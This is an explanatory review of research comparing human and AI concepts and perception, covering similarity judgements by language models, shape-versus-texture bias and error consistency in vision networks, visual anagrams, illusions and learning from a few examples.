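The main experiment by Du and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both long since superseded. Each model answered the same 4.7 million odd-one-out questions that people had answered about the 1,854 THINGS objects. Gemini received the photographs. GPT-3.5 could not process images, so it received each object's name and a short definition.

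The researchers then summarised each set of choices with the method that had produced the 66-number description of people's judgements. It gives every object a list of numbers, none below zero and most of them close to it, and defines the similarity of objects *i* and *j* as

S_ij = x_i1·x_j1 + x_i2·x_j2 + … + x_i66·x_j66

A computer adjusts the numbers until the odd-one-out rule makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Two objects can be similar only if both score high on the same dimension, so most dimensions have a recognisable meaning. For instance, an almond scores mainly on food, and a satellite on electronics and flying. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number in the human description, so this match is not a finding.

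Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. All three sets included dimensions for animals, food and electronics. But 0.4 is a low threshold, since it means one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. The study also counts 38 dimensions shared by people and both models, using a threshold of 0.2, which corresponds to 4%. The abstract describes the models' representations as having fundamental similarities with people's, "while not identical to human ones".

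Many of the differences concern appearance. People's choices yielded dimensions for red, black, white and tubular things, while the models' sets lacked these and had narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. In some triplets, people matched objects by colour while GPT-3.5 matched them by purpose, such as protection. Part of this must come from the inputs, because GPT-3.5 worked from definitions, which contain little information about a particular object's colour. A person who read only the definitions might neglect colour too. But Gemini received the photographs and still had no dimensions for red or black.

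Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. For each dimension, they fitted a model that estimates how strongly a photograph expresses it, and used the estimates to compute how alike the scenes were. They then compared these similarities with the similarities in brain activity, one small patch of the brain at a time. GPT-3.5's dimensions scored about 60% as high as people's own dimensions, and Gemini's about 85%. When they instead fitted weights to the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the scan, the figures rose to 90% and nearly 100%. This is an easier test because fitted weights let each dimension count for more or less as needed, much as linear probing does for a vision network.

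### Instruction tuning and size

Two models are too few to show what makes a language model's concepts more human-like. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, to compare 128 of the THINGS objects. Each model made 35,000 choices, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car. The researchers used each model's choices to build a 30-dimensional map of the objects, then rotated, shifted and resized it to fit the human map as closely as possible. A model's score, R², is the share of the variation in the human map that its fitted map accounts for.

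Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of the score. Parameter count alone correlated 0.45 with the score, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation between models. When the researchers put all the factors into one regression, layer width and the length of text a model can take in each had an effect, but parameter count did not have a detectable effect of its own.

The regression is weaker evidence against an effect of model size than it looks. Wider layers add parameters, so the influence of width and size is largely shared, and the regression attributed it to width. Studdiford and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational.

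The result for instruction tuning could also reflect how well models answer questions, since a model that has only learned to continue text may respond poorly whatever its activations contain. The figures from Linhardt and colleagues help test this because activations can be scored without the model having to reply. Tuning raised the activation scores of the Qwen models by 11 to 14 points and that of Minitron-4B by 19, but barely changed those of the Llama and OpenELM models. So tuning changed how the model arranges words in some families, while in others it probably did more to improve the model's ability to answer.

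A few developers publish versions of a model from successive stages of training, so researchers can compare the stages directly. Studdiford and colleagues tested a small number of these models. The models' similarity judgements matched people's more closely after training on example replies, and more closely still after training on which of two replies people prefer. The match changed little after training on problems whose answers a program can check.

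The size of a vision network, by contrast, was unrelated to how well it matched people's odd-one-out choices. Much of this difference may come from the method. The vision studies mostly compared vectors, and Linhardt and colleagues also found no consistent relation between a language model's size and how well its activations matched people's judgements. They found a clear relation only for prompted answers. The simplest explanation is that small networks of both kinds can hold much of the structure people use, but a language model needs to be larger to use it when answering. Their largest model had 9 billion parameters, so these results are only weak evidence about the far larger commercial models.

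More capable models tended to match people better, but not always. Across the open models, the score correlated 0.74 with results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and knowledge tasks. Studdiford and colleagues added GPT-5.4, a commercial model from 2026, as a rough upper bound because it does so well on such benchmarks, but several open models with much lower benchmark scores matched people better than it did. Even fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored notably high.

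### What text conveys about the senses

In 2023 Raja Marjieh and colleagues tested how much of people's sensory experience a model trained on text can recover. They asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli described in text, covering pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre. The models' ratings correlated significantly with people's in all six, and their colour ratings reproduced the circle that Shepard had found in human ratings. Text therefore conveys a good deal about how sensations relate to one another, although ratings can correlate significantly and still differ a lot.

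People's own judgements may partly explain why models can learn so much about similarity from text. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that people's similarity judgements about pictures and about language agree closely in structure. Models based on language model representations accounted for those judgements best.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied Llama 3 70B, a model trained only on text, without instruction tuning. They gave the model a few descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then had it supply the word for a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, it gave the exact word 89% of the time. The researchers took the model's activations for the new description as its representation of the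 concept. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of single words such as "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the examples give the model context that a bare word lacks.

These vectors correlated 0.78 with people's similarity ratings for 999 pairs of words, compared with 0.46 for fastText. They could also be used to rank things by a property, such as animals by speed. For 48 of 52 combinations of category and property, the predicted order correlated above 0.5 with people's ratings. The median correlation was 0.82, and the weakest was for clothing ranked by age.

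On THINGS triplets, where people had judged photographs, the vectors predicted 52.4% of choices. Guessing would give 33.3% and the noise ceiling was 67.7%, so the text-trained model got a little more than halfway from chance to the ceiling. It erred most often where people had judged by colour or texture. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the human dimensions from the model's vectors, the results were worst for colour, followed by texture and shape. Brain scans of three people viewing the objects showed a similar gap. In the areas that handle the early stages of vision, a description built from human choices explained activity that the model's vectors did not.

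Ratings of words show the limits of text more directly. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, a separate group under a different Xu) used about 4,400 words that people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measured qualities not tied to particular senses or movements, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how far people experience the thing through each sense, and five how far they experience it through actions of particular body parts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated the same words under nearly the same instructions.

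The researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no shortfall in 16 of the 28 comparisons on general scales (four models on seven scales). The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily actions, and all six of these involved GPT-4. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how concrete each word was. Such ratings are public, so the models may have been trained on some of them. That could inflate the agreement, but it would not easily explain why agreement was so much lower for bodily actions.

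The evidence is mixed on whether training on images closes the gap. Qihui Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, improved on their text-only predecessors most on the scales closely related to vision. This link was strong for GPT-4 but weaker for Gemini, and the researchers acknowledge that the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 had no advantage specific to visual judgements. Among the 77 open models, Studdiford and colleagues found that training on images made no difference when considered alone, and predicted a slightly worse match once they allowed for other factors. However, few of their models had such training, and they tested words, whereas much of what images could teach is how particular things look.

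### Coherence across tasks

If a person's choices, ratings and descriptions all draw on the same concepts, they should imply roughly the same map of which things are similar. Matching people on a single task cannot show whether a model has this consistency. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested for it with fifteen tools and fifteen reptiles and amphibians. The three sets of human data came from Dutch-speaking Belgians who had listed features of each thing, Americans who chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and Americans who rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7. Despite the differences in language, country and task, the three maps shared between 72% and 96% of their variation.

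The researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model a few years earlier. The table shows the share of the variation in each human map that GPT-3's maps accounted for.

| Map from GPT-3's | Human features | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

The map from GPT-3's ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in GPT-3's other two maps. Suresh and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 may lack the stable core of concepts that people seem to apply to every task. They suggested that this is because a language model computes each word's representation afresh from the surrounding text. FLAN, a family of Google models, was not coherent either, and one version's ratings did not separate the animals from the tools. Asking models to reason before answering brought their answers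 closer to people's, but made only some of the models more coherent.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, that GPT-3's ratings were mostly at fault, since its features and choices both matched people's quite well. Models of that period may simply have been poor at rating pairs on a numerical scale. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also prompted models for pair ratings, and those from a small Llama 2 model correlated only 0.245 with people's. The human result is also less impressive than 96% suggests, because the maps from people's choices and ratings mainly separated animals from tools and showed little structure within each group. Any two maps that make this distinction will look much alike.

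*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the 2023 study as evidence of a fundamental difference between people and language models, although the models it tested have been superseded. Later evidence is more mixed. Ningyu Xu and colleagues found that the similarity structure in Llama 3 70B barely depended on which descriptions came before the new one. The structure with 24 examples correlated 0.97 with the structure with 120, and with a single example the correlation was 0.80. This is a milder test than comparing features with ratings, however, because only the examples changed, not the task.

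Other work has found inconsistencies that a similarity map would not reveal. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested, for example, defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them. In 2025, Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models' word vectors with classic psychological data on categories, including how typical people consider each member to be. People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. The vectors recovered the broad categories well but reflected differences in typicality only weakly. A model could therefore correctly judge a robin to be more like a penguin than a hammer, yet capture little of the structure within the category *bird*.

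None of these experiments repeats the three-task comparison on a current model. GPT-5.4's result in the study of open models came from one kind of question, so it measures agreement but not coherence. A repeat would need far more than thirty concepts and, above all, finer distinctions within each category.

### Emotions, idioms and moral words

Most of this evidence concerns things one can photograph. Among those, Studdiford and colleagues found that models agreed with people more on furniture and containers than on animals and food, and less on words with several meanings. They repeated their analysis with 213 words for emotions. Instruction tuning again predicted how well a model matched people, as did the width of its layers when considered alone. This shows that the same features of a model matter for both kinds of concept, though models may not match people as well on emotions as on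 physical things.

Models may agree less with people on non-literal language. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared people and models on sentences that included idioms, sarcasm and recent slang. The models matched people fairly well on a surface-level comparison of responses, but less well under RSA, where they agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The Llama model's correlation with people was 0.32 on idioms and about zero on sarcasm.

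Researchers in this area have studied value-laden words mostly through ratings. Qihui Xu and colleagues included *justice* among their words, and on the scale from bad to good, all four models agreed with individual people at least as well as people agreed with one another. Such ratings can show that a model treats justice as a good thing, as people do, but not whether it would call the same verdicts just. To test that, researchers would have to present disputed cases and compare the model's judgements with people's, including how much people disagree among themselves.

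## Conflicting cues and shared mistakes

Shape and texture usually lead to the same answer. A network can label a photograph of a cat correctly from either the cat's outline or its fur, so researchers cannot tell from its correct answers which one it used. They can separate the two cues by making pictures in which they conflict and checking which one the network's answer matches. They can also study mistakes, because two observers who rely on the same cues should tend to misclassify the same pictures.

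### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave a photograph of a cat the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (CNN), labelled an ordinary cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71% confidence. People still called the cat with elephant skin a cat, but ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

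The full test had 1,280 of these hybrids, made from sixteen categories such as bottles, trucks and bears. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. The noise limits further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that pass each picture through their layers only once. Participants then had a second and a half to click one of sixteen icons. They were told there was no right answer, and the instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The study collected 48,560 trials from 97 observers across this test and eight other experiments.

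Some of the other experiments used silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain little or no texture. The networks did much worse on these than people did, but possibly only because they had trained on photographs and had never seen a silhouette. The hybrids look more like natural images. The researchers also made them only from objects and textures that all four networks had recognised when shown separately, so a network that ignored the cat's shape had been able to recognise that cat in the original image.

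Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, among those that follow either cue:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on restyled images | 81% |

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, and many of the hybrids were hard for both people and networks. Suppose a network names the shape on 40 of 100 hybrids, the texture on 10 and something else on the other 50. Its shape bias is 80%, because 40 of the 50 counted answers match the shape, although it named the shape on only 40% of all the hybrids.

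### How training changes the bias

The last row of the table comes from an experiment on the origin of the bias. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that a network has little need to learn shapes to classify ImageNet photographs. They tested this with BagNets, which can only combine evidence from small patches and cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. A BagNet limited to patches nine pixels wide had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

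The researchers then built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting each ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left the shapes largely intact but made the textures useless for predicting the label. The BagNet's score fell to 10% on these pictures, while a ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79%. That ResNet-50 also had a shape bias of 81% on the hybrids. The same architecture can therefore learn either preference, depending on its training pictures.

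Training on restyled pictures also made the network better at handling almost every kind of distortion the researchers tried, such as noise and reduced contrast, but not blur. It had not trained on any of these distortions. Its top prediction was right for only 60% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76% for the standard version, but training on both restyled and ordinary pictures and then fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the figure to just under 77%. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for training and testing, so the network could not have learned the quirks of one program. But it had still been trained to ignore repainted surfaces, which is what the hybrids test.

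Networks can become less dependent on texture without training on paintings. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), by Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith, examined data augmentation, the routine practice of altering training pictures at random. Developers often crop a small region from each photograph, which may show plenty of fur but little of the animal's outline. Less severe crops, combined with colour distortion, noise and blur, produced networks that followed shape most of the time. Changing the architecture or the training objective had much smaller effects. Hermann and colleagues could also recover shape information from the internal activations of networks that classified images by texture, so those networks were giving little weight to information they had.

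### Larger models and other kinds of model

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people on seventeen sets of altered pictures. The people completed 85,120 trials. Vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture from the first layer, had a higher shape bias than most convolutional networks, but none of the 52 models matched people.

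Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on pictures they have altered slightly to fool it, raised shape bias especially reliably. Stronger training raised shape bias further but also made the network more sensitive to ordinary distortions. Turning a picture by 90 degrees halved accuracy. The training therefore made networks more like people in their shape bias but less like people in how they handled distortions.

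Later models closed most of the gap in shape bias. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) that their largest model, trained on about four billion images, had a shape bias of 87%. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos used image generators to classify pictures. They added noise to each picture, had the generator remove it once for each possible label, such as "cat" or "elephant", and chose the label that gave the most accurate reconstruction. Google's Imagen had a shape bias of 99%.

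Imagen's shape-bias score is higher than people's, so a higher score may not mean a more human-like model. The reason for Imagen's score is also uncertain. These generators learn by removing noise, and noise destroys fine texture before it destroys outlines. When Jaini and colleagues added the same kind of noise to a ResNet-50's training pictures, its shape bias also rose sharply. This result fits Hermann's finding about augmentation and suggests that the effect doesn't depend on generating pictures.

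Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, can rely more or less on shape depending on how the question is worded. Gavrikov and colleagues found in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that these models tended to follow shape more than their image encoders did on their own. In a 2024 version of the work, changing only the wording of the prompt moved shape bias between 49% and 72%. The 96% shape bias measured in people came from neutral instructions, so a comparison with a model should use equally neutral ones.

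### Mistakes on the same pictures

Two observers can have the same accuracy and the same shape bias but fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far they fail on the same ones, beyond what their accuracies predict. If two observers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They should therefore agree on 68% by chance. The measure, a statistic called Cohen's kappa, is

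κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers agree on 75% of pictures, κ is 0.07/0.32, or about 0.22. A κ of 1 would mean that they always succeed and fail together, and a κ of 0 would mean that they agree only as often as expected by chance. If they never made a mistake on the same picture, they would agree on 60%, giving a κ of −0.25.

Two observers "agree" here when both are right or both are wrong. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a model calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. Error consistency can therefore show that two observers find the same pictures difficult, but they may still misread them in different ways.

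On the sketches, Geirhos and colleagues found that most of the 52 models failed on much the same pictures as one another, whatever their architecture or training objective. People also failed on the same pictures as one another, but on different pictures from the models. Some models trained on far more data were exceptions. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and a group of models trained on 940 million images made errors much closer to people's. For the first time, some models' errors matched people's better than they matched those of standard networks.

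The effect of training data was mixed across the seventeen sets. People were more robust than most models on five of them: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, shape-texture hybrids and blurred pictures. On these five, the more accurate models also made more human-like errors, and training on ten to a thousand times more pictures generally made models both more accurate and more human-like in their errors. On the other twelve, which included noise, rotation and reduced contrast, the models had overtaken people in accuracy, and the more accurate ones did not make more human-like errors.

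Part of that difference may come from the measure. If a person is right on 80% of pictures and a model on 95%, they would agree on 77% by chance. Even if the person also got wrong every picture the model did, they would agree on only 85%. The highest possible κ is then 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35. A model that is much more accurate than people cannot have a high error consistency with them, because it makes too few mistakes. This limit matters much less when accuracies are close, so it probably does not explain the whole gap on those twelve sets.

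The quantity of data alone does not explain CLIP's result. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images labelled largely by another network, was more accurate than people overall but had poor error consistency with them. Geirhos and colleagues also used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a new ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it was no more robust than a standard one. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's own method also did not do well. CLIP's advantage seemed to depend on combining the method with a vision transformer.

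The researchers suggested that models make the same mistakes because they rely on the same shortcuts in their training pictures. If so, two networks with the same architecture but different training pictures should share fewer mistakes than two networks with different architectures trained on the same pictures. They found this pattern when they compared networks trained on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet. Shared mistakes are therefore evidence of shared training data as well as of similar visual processing, including when models share them with people. For example, a model trained on hundreds of millions of human captions may do poorly on some pictures because the captions are vague or inconsistent.

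### Pictures made from the same pieces

A model can raise its shape bias by recognising shapes better or by ignoring textures. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Fel and colleagues designed a test that separates these possibilities. Each anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same sixteen square pieces, arranged to show a different animal in each, such as a wolf and an elephant. An image generator produced each pair by refining both arrangements at once. Because the two pictures share the same pieces, a model that uses only local details should give the same answer for both.

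A model scores a point only if it names both animals correctly. With nine possible animals, random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81, or about 1.2%. The test had 72 pairs, and the table shows scores for some of the 86 models.

| Model | Training or design | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNets | See only small patches | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
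| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching captions | 77.8% |

The best models approached people's score. The BagNets recognised many ordinary photographs, so their near-chance results suggest that the joins between pieces do not reveal the answer. ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), yet SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. But SigLIP matched people's similarity judgements poorly before researchers adjusted its vectors. Recognising an animal from the arrangement of its parts is evidently a separate ability from judging its similarity to other animals as people would.

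Training on restyled pictures greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Adversarial training had the same result, as did silencing all but the most active units in each layer. Across the 86 models, shape bias and anagram scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues had already adjusted shape bias to give less credit to models that seldom recognised the shape.

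They also erased the conflicting texture from the background of the original hybrids, leaving it only inside the object. The object's shape stayed the same, but the models' shape bias rose consistently. For standard networks, it rose about as much as it did with training on restyled pictures. The ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures still seemed to rely on small patches with distinctive texture. Much of its 81% shape bias therefore probably reflects a weaker response to texture, with little improvement in how it combines the parts of an object.

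To find out how the successful models combined the parts, the researchers restricted attention, the mechanism that lets each image patch in a vision transformer draw on other patches. DINOv2's anagram score fell sharply when each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, especially when the researchers restricted the middle layers. The score hardly changed when they blocked nearby patches but left distant ones available.

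Researchers disagree about whether architecture or training matters more. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that texture bias in purely feed-forward convolutional networks comes from their architecture and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. The restyled ResNet-50 looks like a counterexample when judged by shape bias, but much less so when judged by anagram score. Architecture does have an effect, since changing how ViT-B/16 encodes patch positions more than doubled its anagram score, to over 51%. But SigLIP's encoder shares its basic transformer design with the ViT-B/16 that scored 23.6%, so the ability to relate distant patches is not enough without suitable training. Doshi and colleagues credit training objectives that require a model to connect small crops with the whole scene. However, the highest-scoring models also trained on many more pictures than ImageNet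 contains, and the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra data.

Anagrams are unusual pictures, painted by a generator in a uniform black texture, and a high score on them does not guarantee human-like recognition of other pictures. The small number of pairs is not a serious problem, since Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440 pairs and obtained nearly the same ranking, but the kind of picture may be. In a study led by the neuroscientist Biyu He, more than 200 networks and a group of people identified objects in 240 altered pictures. Deutschlandfunk reported in *Studie* (2026) that the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette identified the object. When the researchers filled outlines of animals with small crosses, people still named the animals easily, but most of the networks failed, labelling cats and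 butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail.

Scale may help with outlines too. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 50 people and 1,038 networks had to recognise everyday objects from broken contours. The group's earlier paper, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), found that people needed few fragments, while most networks barely beat chance. Networks trained on about five billion images came closer to people. People also did better with short lines that followed the contour than with dots, and networks showed this preference more strongly as their training sets grew.

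### Texture in networks and in the brain

Networks predict activity in the human visual system well, which is puzzling if people see shape differently from most networks. Texture may explain this. People easily notice when an object's parts are scrambled, but Jagadeesh and Gardner, in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (2022), found that brain areas associated with recognising categories do not distinguish an object from a scramble with matching visual features, though they do distinguish one category from another. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to how the features were arranged.

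In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) tested whether this shared insensitivity explains the predictions. They recorded electrical activity from people's scalps as they looked at pictures, then tried to predict it from a network's features. Features from synthetic textures made to match the pictures predicted the activity as well as features from the original pictures did. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* also reports a texture bias, in an area of the monkey brain involved in object recognition, based on recordings made while the shape, texture and pose of unfamiliar objects were varied separately.

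*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) starts from the observation that improving a network's object recognition does not reliably improve its predictions of brain activity. This would make sense if, as the title claims, the predictions depend mainly on texture-like features, which a network can acquire without learning to use overall form. If so, a network that predicts activity in the visual cortex well may have captured something real about a stage of human vision while missing whatever the rest of the brain does with the arrangement of parts.

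A network that predicts brain activity can still differ from the brain in other ways. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar recorded from 288 sites in the brains of two monkeys, in an area important for object recognition. According to Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente* (2026), networks predicted the recordings reasonably well, but the recordings failed to predict many of the networks' features. Each monkey's recordings, by contrast, predicted the other's. Increasing a model's capacity improved its predictions of the brain but made the reverse predictions worse. The features with the closest counterparts in the brain also better predicted how people and monkeys performed, so networks seem to differ from both in the features without close counterparts.

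Two systems can both rely on texture but perceive it differently. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) compared a range of convolutional networks and found that those usually considered better models of the visual system did not represent textures in a more human-like way.

*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, July 2026) reported that vision transformers matched human perception of textures better than a convolutional network did. The researchers used three algorithms to make synthetic versions of natural textures, ranging from simple black-and-white patterns to realistic colour textures. They then showed 51 people three grey-scale textures for a fifth of a second, two of one type and one of another, and asked them to find the odd one. People easily distinguished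 the simple patterns from everything else but often confused the other types with one another. The similarities between types followed a similar pattern in three vision transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT) but not in VGG-19, the only convolutional network tested.

This is weak evidence that transformers have an advantage. Four types of texture make only six pairs, so each correlation with people rests on six points. Three of the pairs include the simple patterns, so a model could match people well just by separating those patterns from the rest. The paper attributes the difference to architecture and describes all four models as trained on ImageNet. But CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, so it differs from VGG-19 in training data as well as architecture.

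### Depth cues and visual illusions

Most tests of shape bias treat shape as an outline, but people also use shading and shadows to see an object's form in depth. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used computer models of objects to add or remove such cues. With the outer contour as the only shape cue, five leading networks identified objects by shape on 35% of trials and by texture on 27%. People, who were told which cue to use, scored 87% by shape and 56% by texture. Because the tasks differed, these figures can't be used to compare shape bias between people and networks, but they do show that people identified objects by outline more often than the networks did by outline and texture combined.

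Networks can pick up other depth cues without anyone teaching them about depth. In *DepthCues*, Danier and colleagues (2024) tested twenty vision models on cues such as perspective and one object hiding another. Newer and larger models represented these cues better. Size illusions are therefore a natural next test, because many psychologists explain them by perceived depth. In the Ponzo illusion, for example, two bars of equal length lie across a pair of converging lines. The bar nearer the point where the lines meet looks longer, possibly because the lines make it seem farther away.

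Vision-language models sometimes respond to visual illusions as people do. In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023), Zhang and colleagues found that the models' answers agreed little with people's overall, but that larger models were more susceptible to the illusions. The larger models may have a bias of their own, or they may be repeating what their training text says about such illusions.

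Tomer Ullman tested for copied answers in *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024). He showed vision-language models pictures that resembled famous illusions but contained no trick, such as circles that really did differ in size. Many models treated them as illusions anyway. A person would see the difference, so these models were probably responding to the pictures' resemblance to famous illusions. Newer models may judge such pictures better, but the control remains useful for any model that appears to share a human illusion.

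The Watanabe illusion study found that the middle layers of a vision-language model favoured the correct answer, while the late layers gave the human-like error. This fits a copied report, since the model seems to have had the correct answer before something closer to the output replaced it. In people, the error usually comes first, and knowledge corrects only what they say. The bars in a Ponzo picture still look unequal to someone who has measured them, even though that person can report that they are equal.

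The order of the layers does not settle the question, however. Two equal bars also cast equal images on a person's retina, and the illusion arises when the brain combines them with the surrounding lines. A model whose late layers combined the bars with their context could show the same sequence without having copied anything. Researchers could test between these explanations by varying the angle of the lines and checking whether the model's error grows and shrinks as people's does. Text that only describes the illusion would give little guidance on the size of the error at each angle.

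Another check is to test models trained without any text. PredNet, a network trained only to predict the next frame of a video, predicted rotation when researchers in 2018 showed it "Rotating Snakes", a still image that appears to turn. This suggests that learning to predict ordinary scenes can be enough to produce the illusion, even without descriptions of it. But when Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) retrained ten copies of the network on the same videos, the copies differed widely in whether they reproduced the illusion. People also see motion in grey versions of the picture, but none of the ten copies predicted any.

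## Learning from a few examples

Similarity judgements and conflicting cues give indirect evidence about inductive bias. Researchers can test it more directly by giving people and models the same few examples of a new concept and comparing which other cases each group thinks belong to it. The examples fit several rules equally well, so any preference among the rules must come from the learner. The number game works this way, and researchers have since built similar tests from photographs, invented objects and made-up words.

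Made-up material helps because a model cannot have read the answers, though its preferences may still come from its training text or pictures.

To teach a network from a few examples, researchers can fit a simple learner to its representations of them, train the network itself on them, or put them in a prompt (in-context learning). Only in-context learning relies entirely on the finished model to generalise.

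### Two games with photographs

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, made two learning games from the THINGS photographs. In one, 91 people delivered pictured objects to one of two dinosaurs with different tastes and were told after each delivery whether they had chosen correctly. The hidden rule was based on how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related the objects were, with one property used for each participant. In the other game, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures to earn points, which depended on one of the same three properties. No participant saw the same picture twice in the 120 deliveries or 60 choices, so remembering individual pictures did not help, but people still did well within a few trials.

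To compare networks with people, the researchers attached the same simple learner to each of 86 sets of representations. Before each trial, they trained this learner on the network's vectors for the pictures the participant had already seen, together with the correct answers, and had it predict the answer for the next picture. In the dinosaur game the learner was a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They then tested how well its predictions accounted for the participant's choices, using

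McFadden's R² = 1 − L_model / L_random

where L measures how improbable a model makes the actual choices (the negative log likelihood). Random guessing scores 0. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 0.6 would score about 0.26.

The test used the same learner for every network, so it compares representations rather than whole systems. But the representations themselves can create an inductive bias, because the learner penalizes large weights and needs only small weights to use a property that dominates a network's vectors. Two networks may both contain enough information to tell metal from wood, but the learner will need fewer examples to pick up the rule from the network in which metal stands out more.

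All but one of the 86 models predicted people's choices better than chance. Versions of CLIP, the caption-matching network, took the top seven places in the dinosaur game and the top six in the points game. Several of them predicted choices better than the descriptions the researchers had used to define the rules. A learner that starts with the right properties wouldn't be expected to make the mistakes people typically make, but Demircan and colleagues show trials on which CLIP and people both chose wrongly.

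| Property of the network | Correlation with its match to people |
|---|---|
| Resemblance to the descriptions that defined the rules | 0.67 |
| Number of training images | 0.52 |
| Number of parameters | 0.48 |
| Separation between kinds of object | 0.29 |
| Number of dimensions its vectors effectively use | −0.32 |

The correlation with size conflicts with the 2022 odd-one-out study, in which size made no difference. Demircan and colleagues suggest that learning tasks require more of a representation than similarity judgements do. They may be right, but size, training data and training objective varied together across these networks, so the correlation does not show the effect of size alone.

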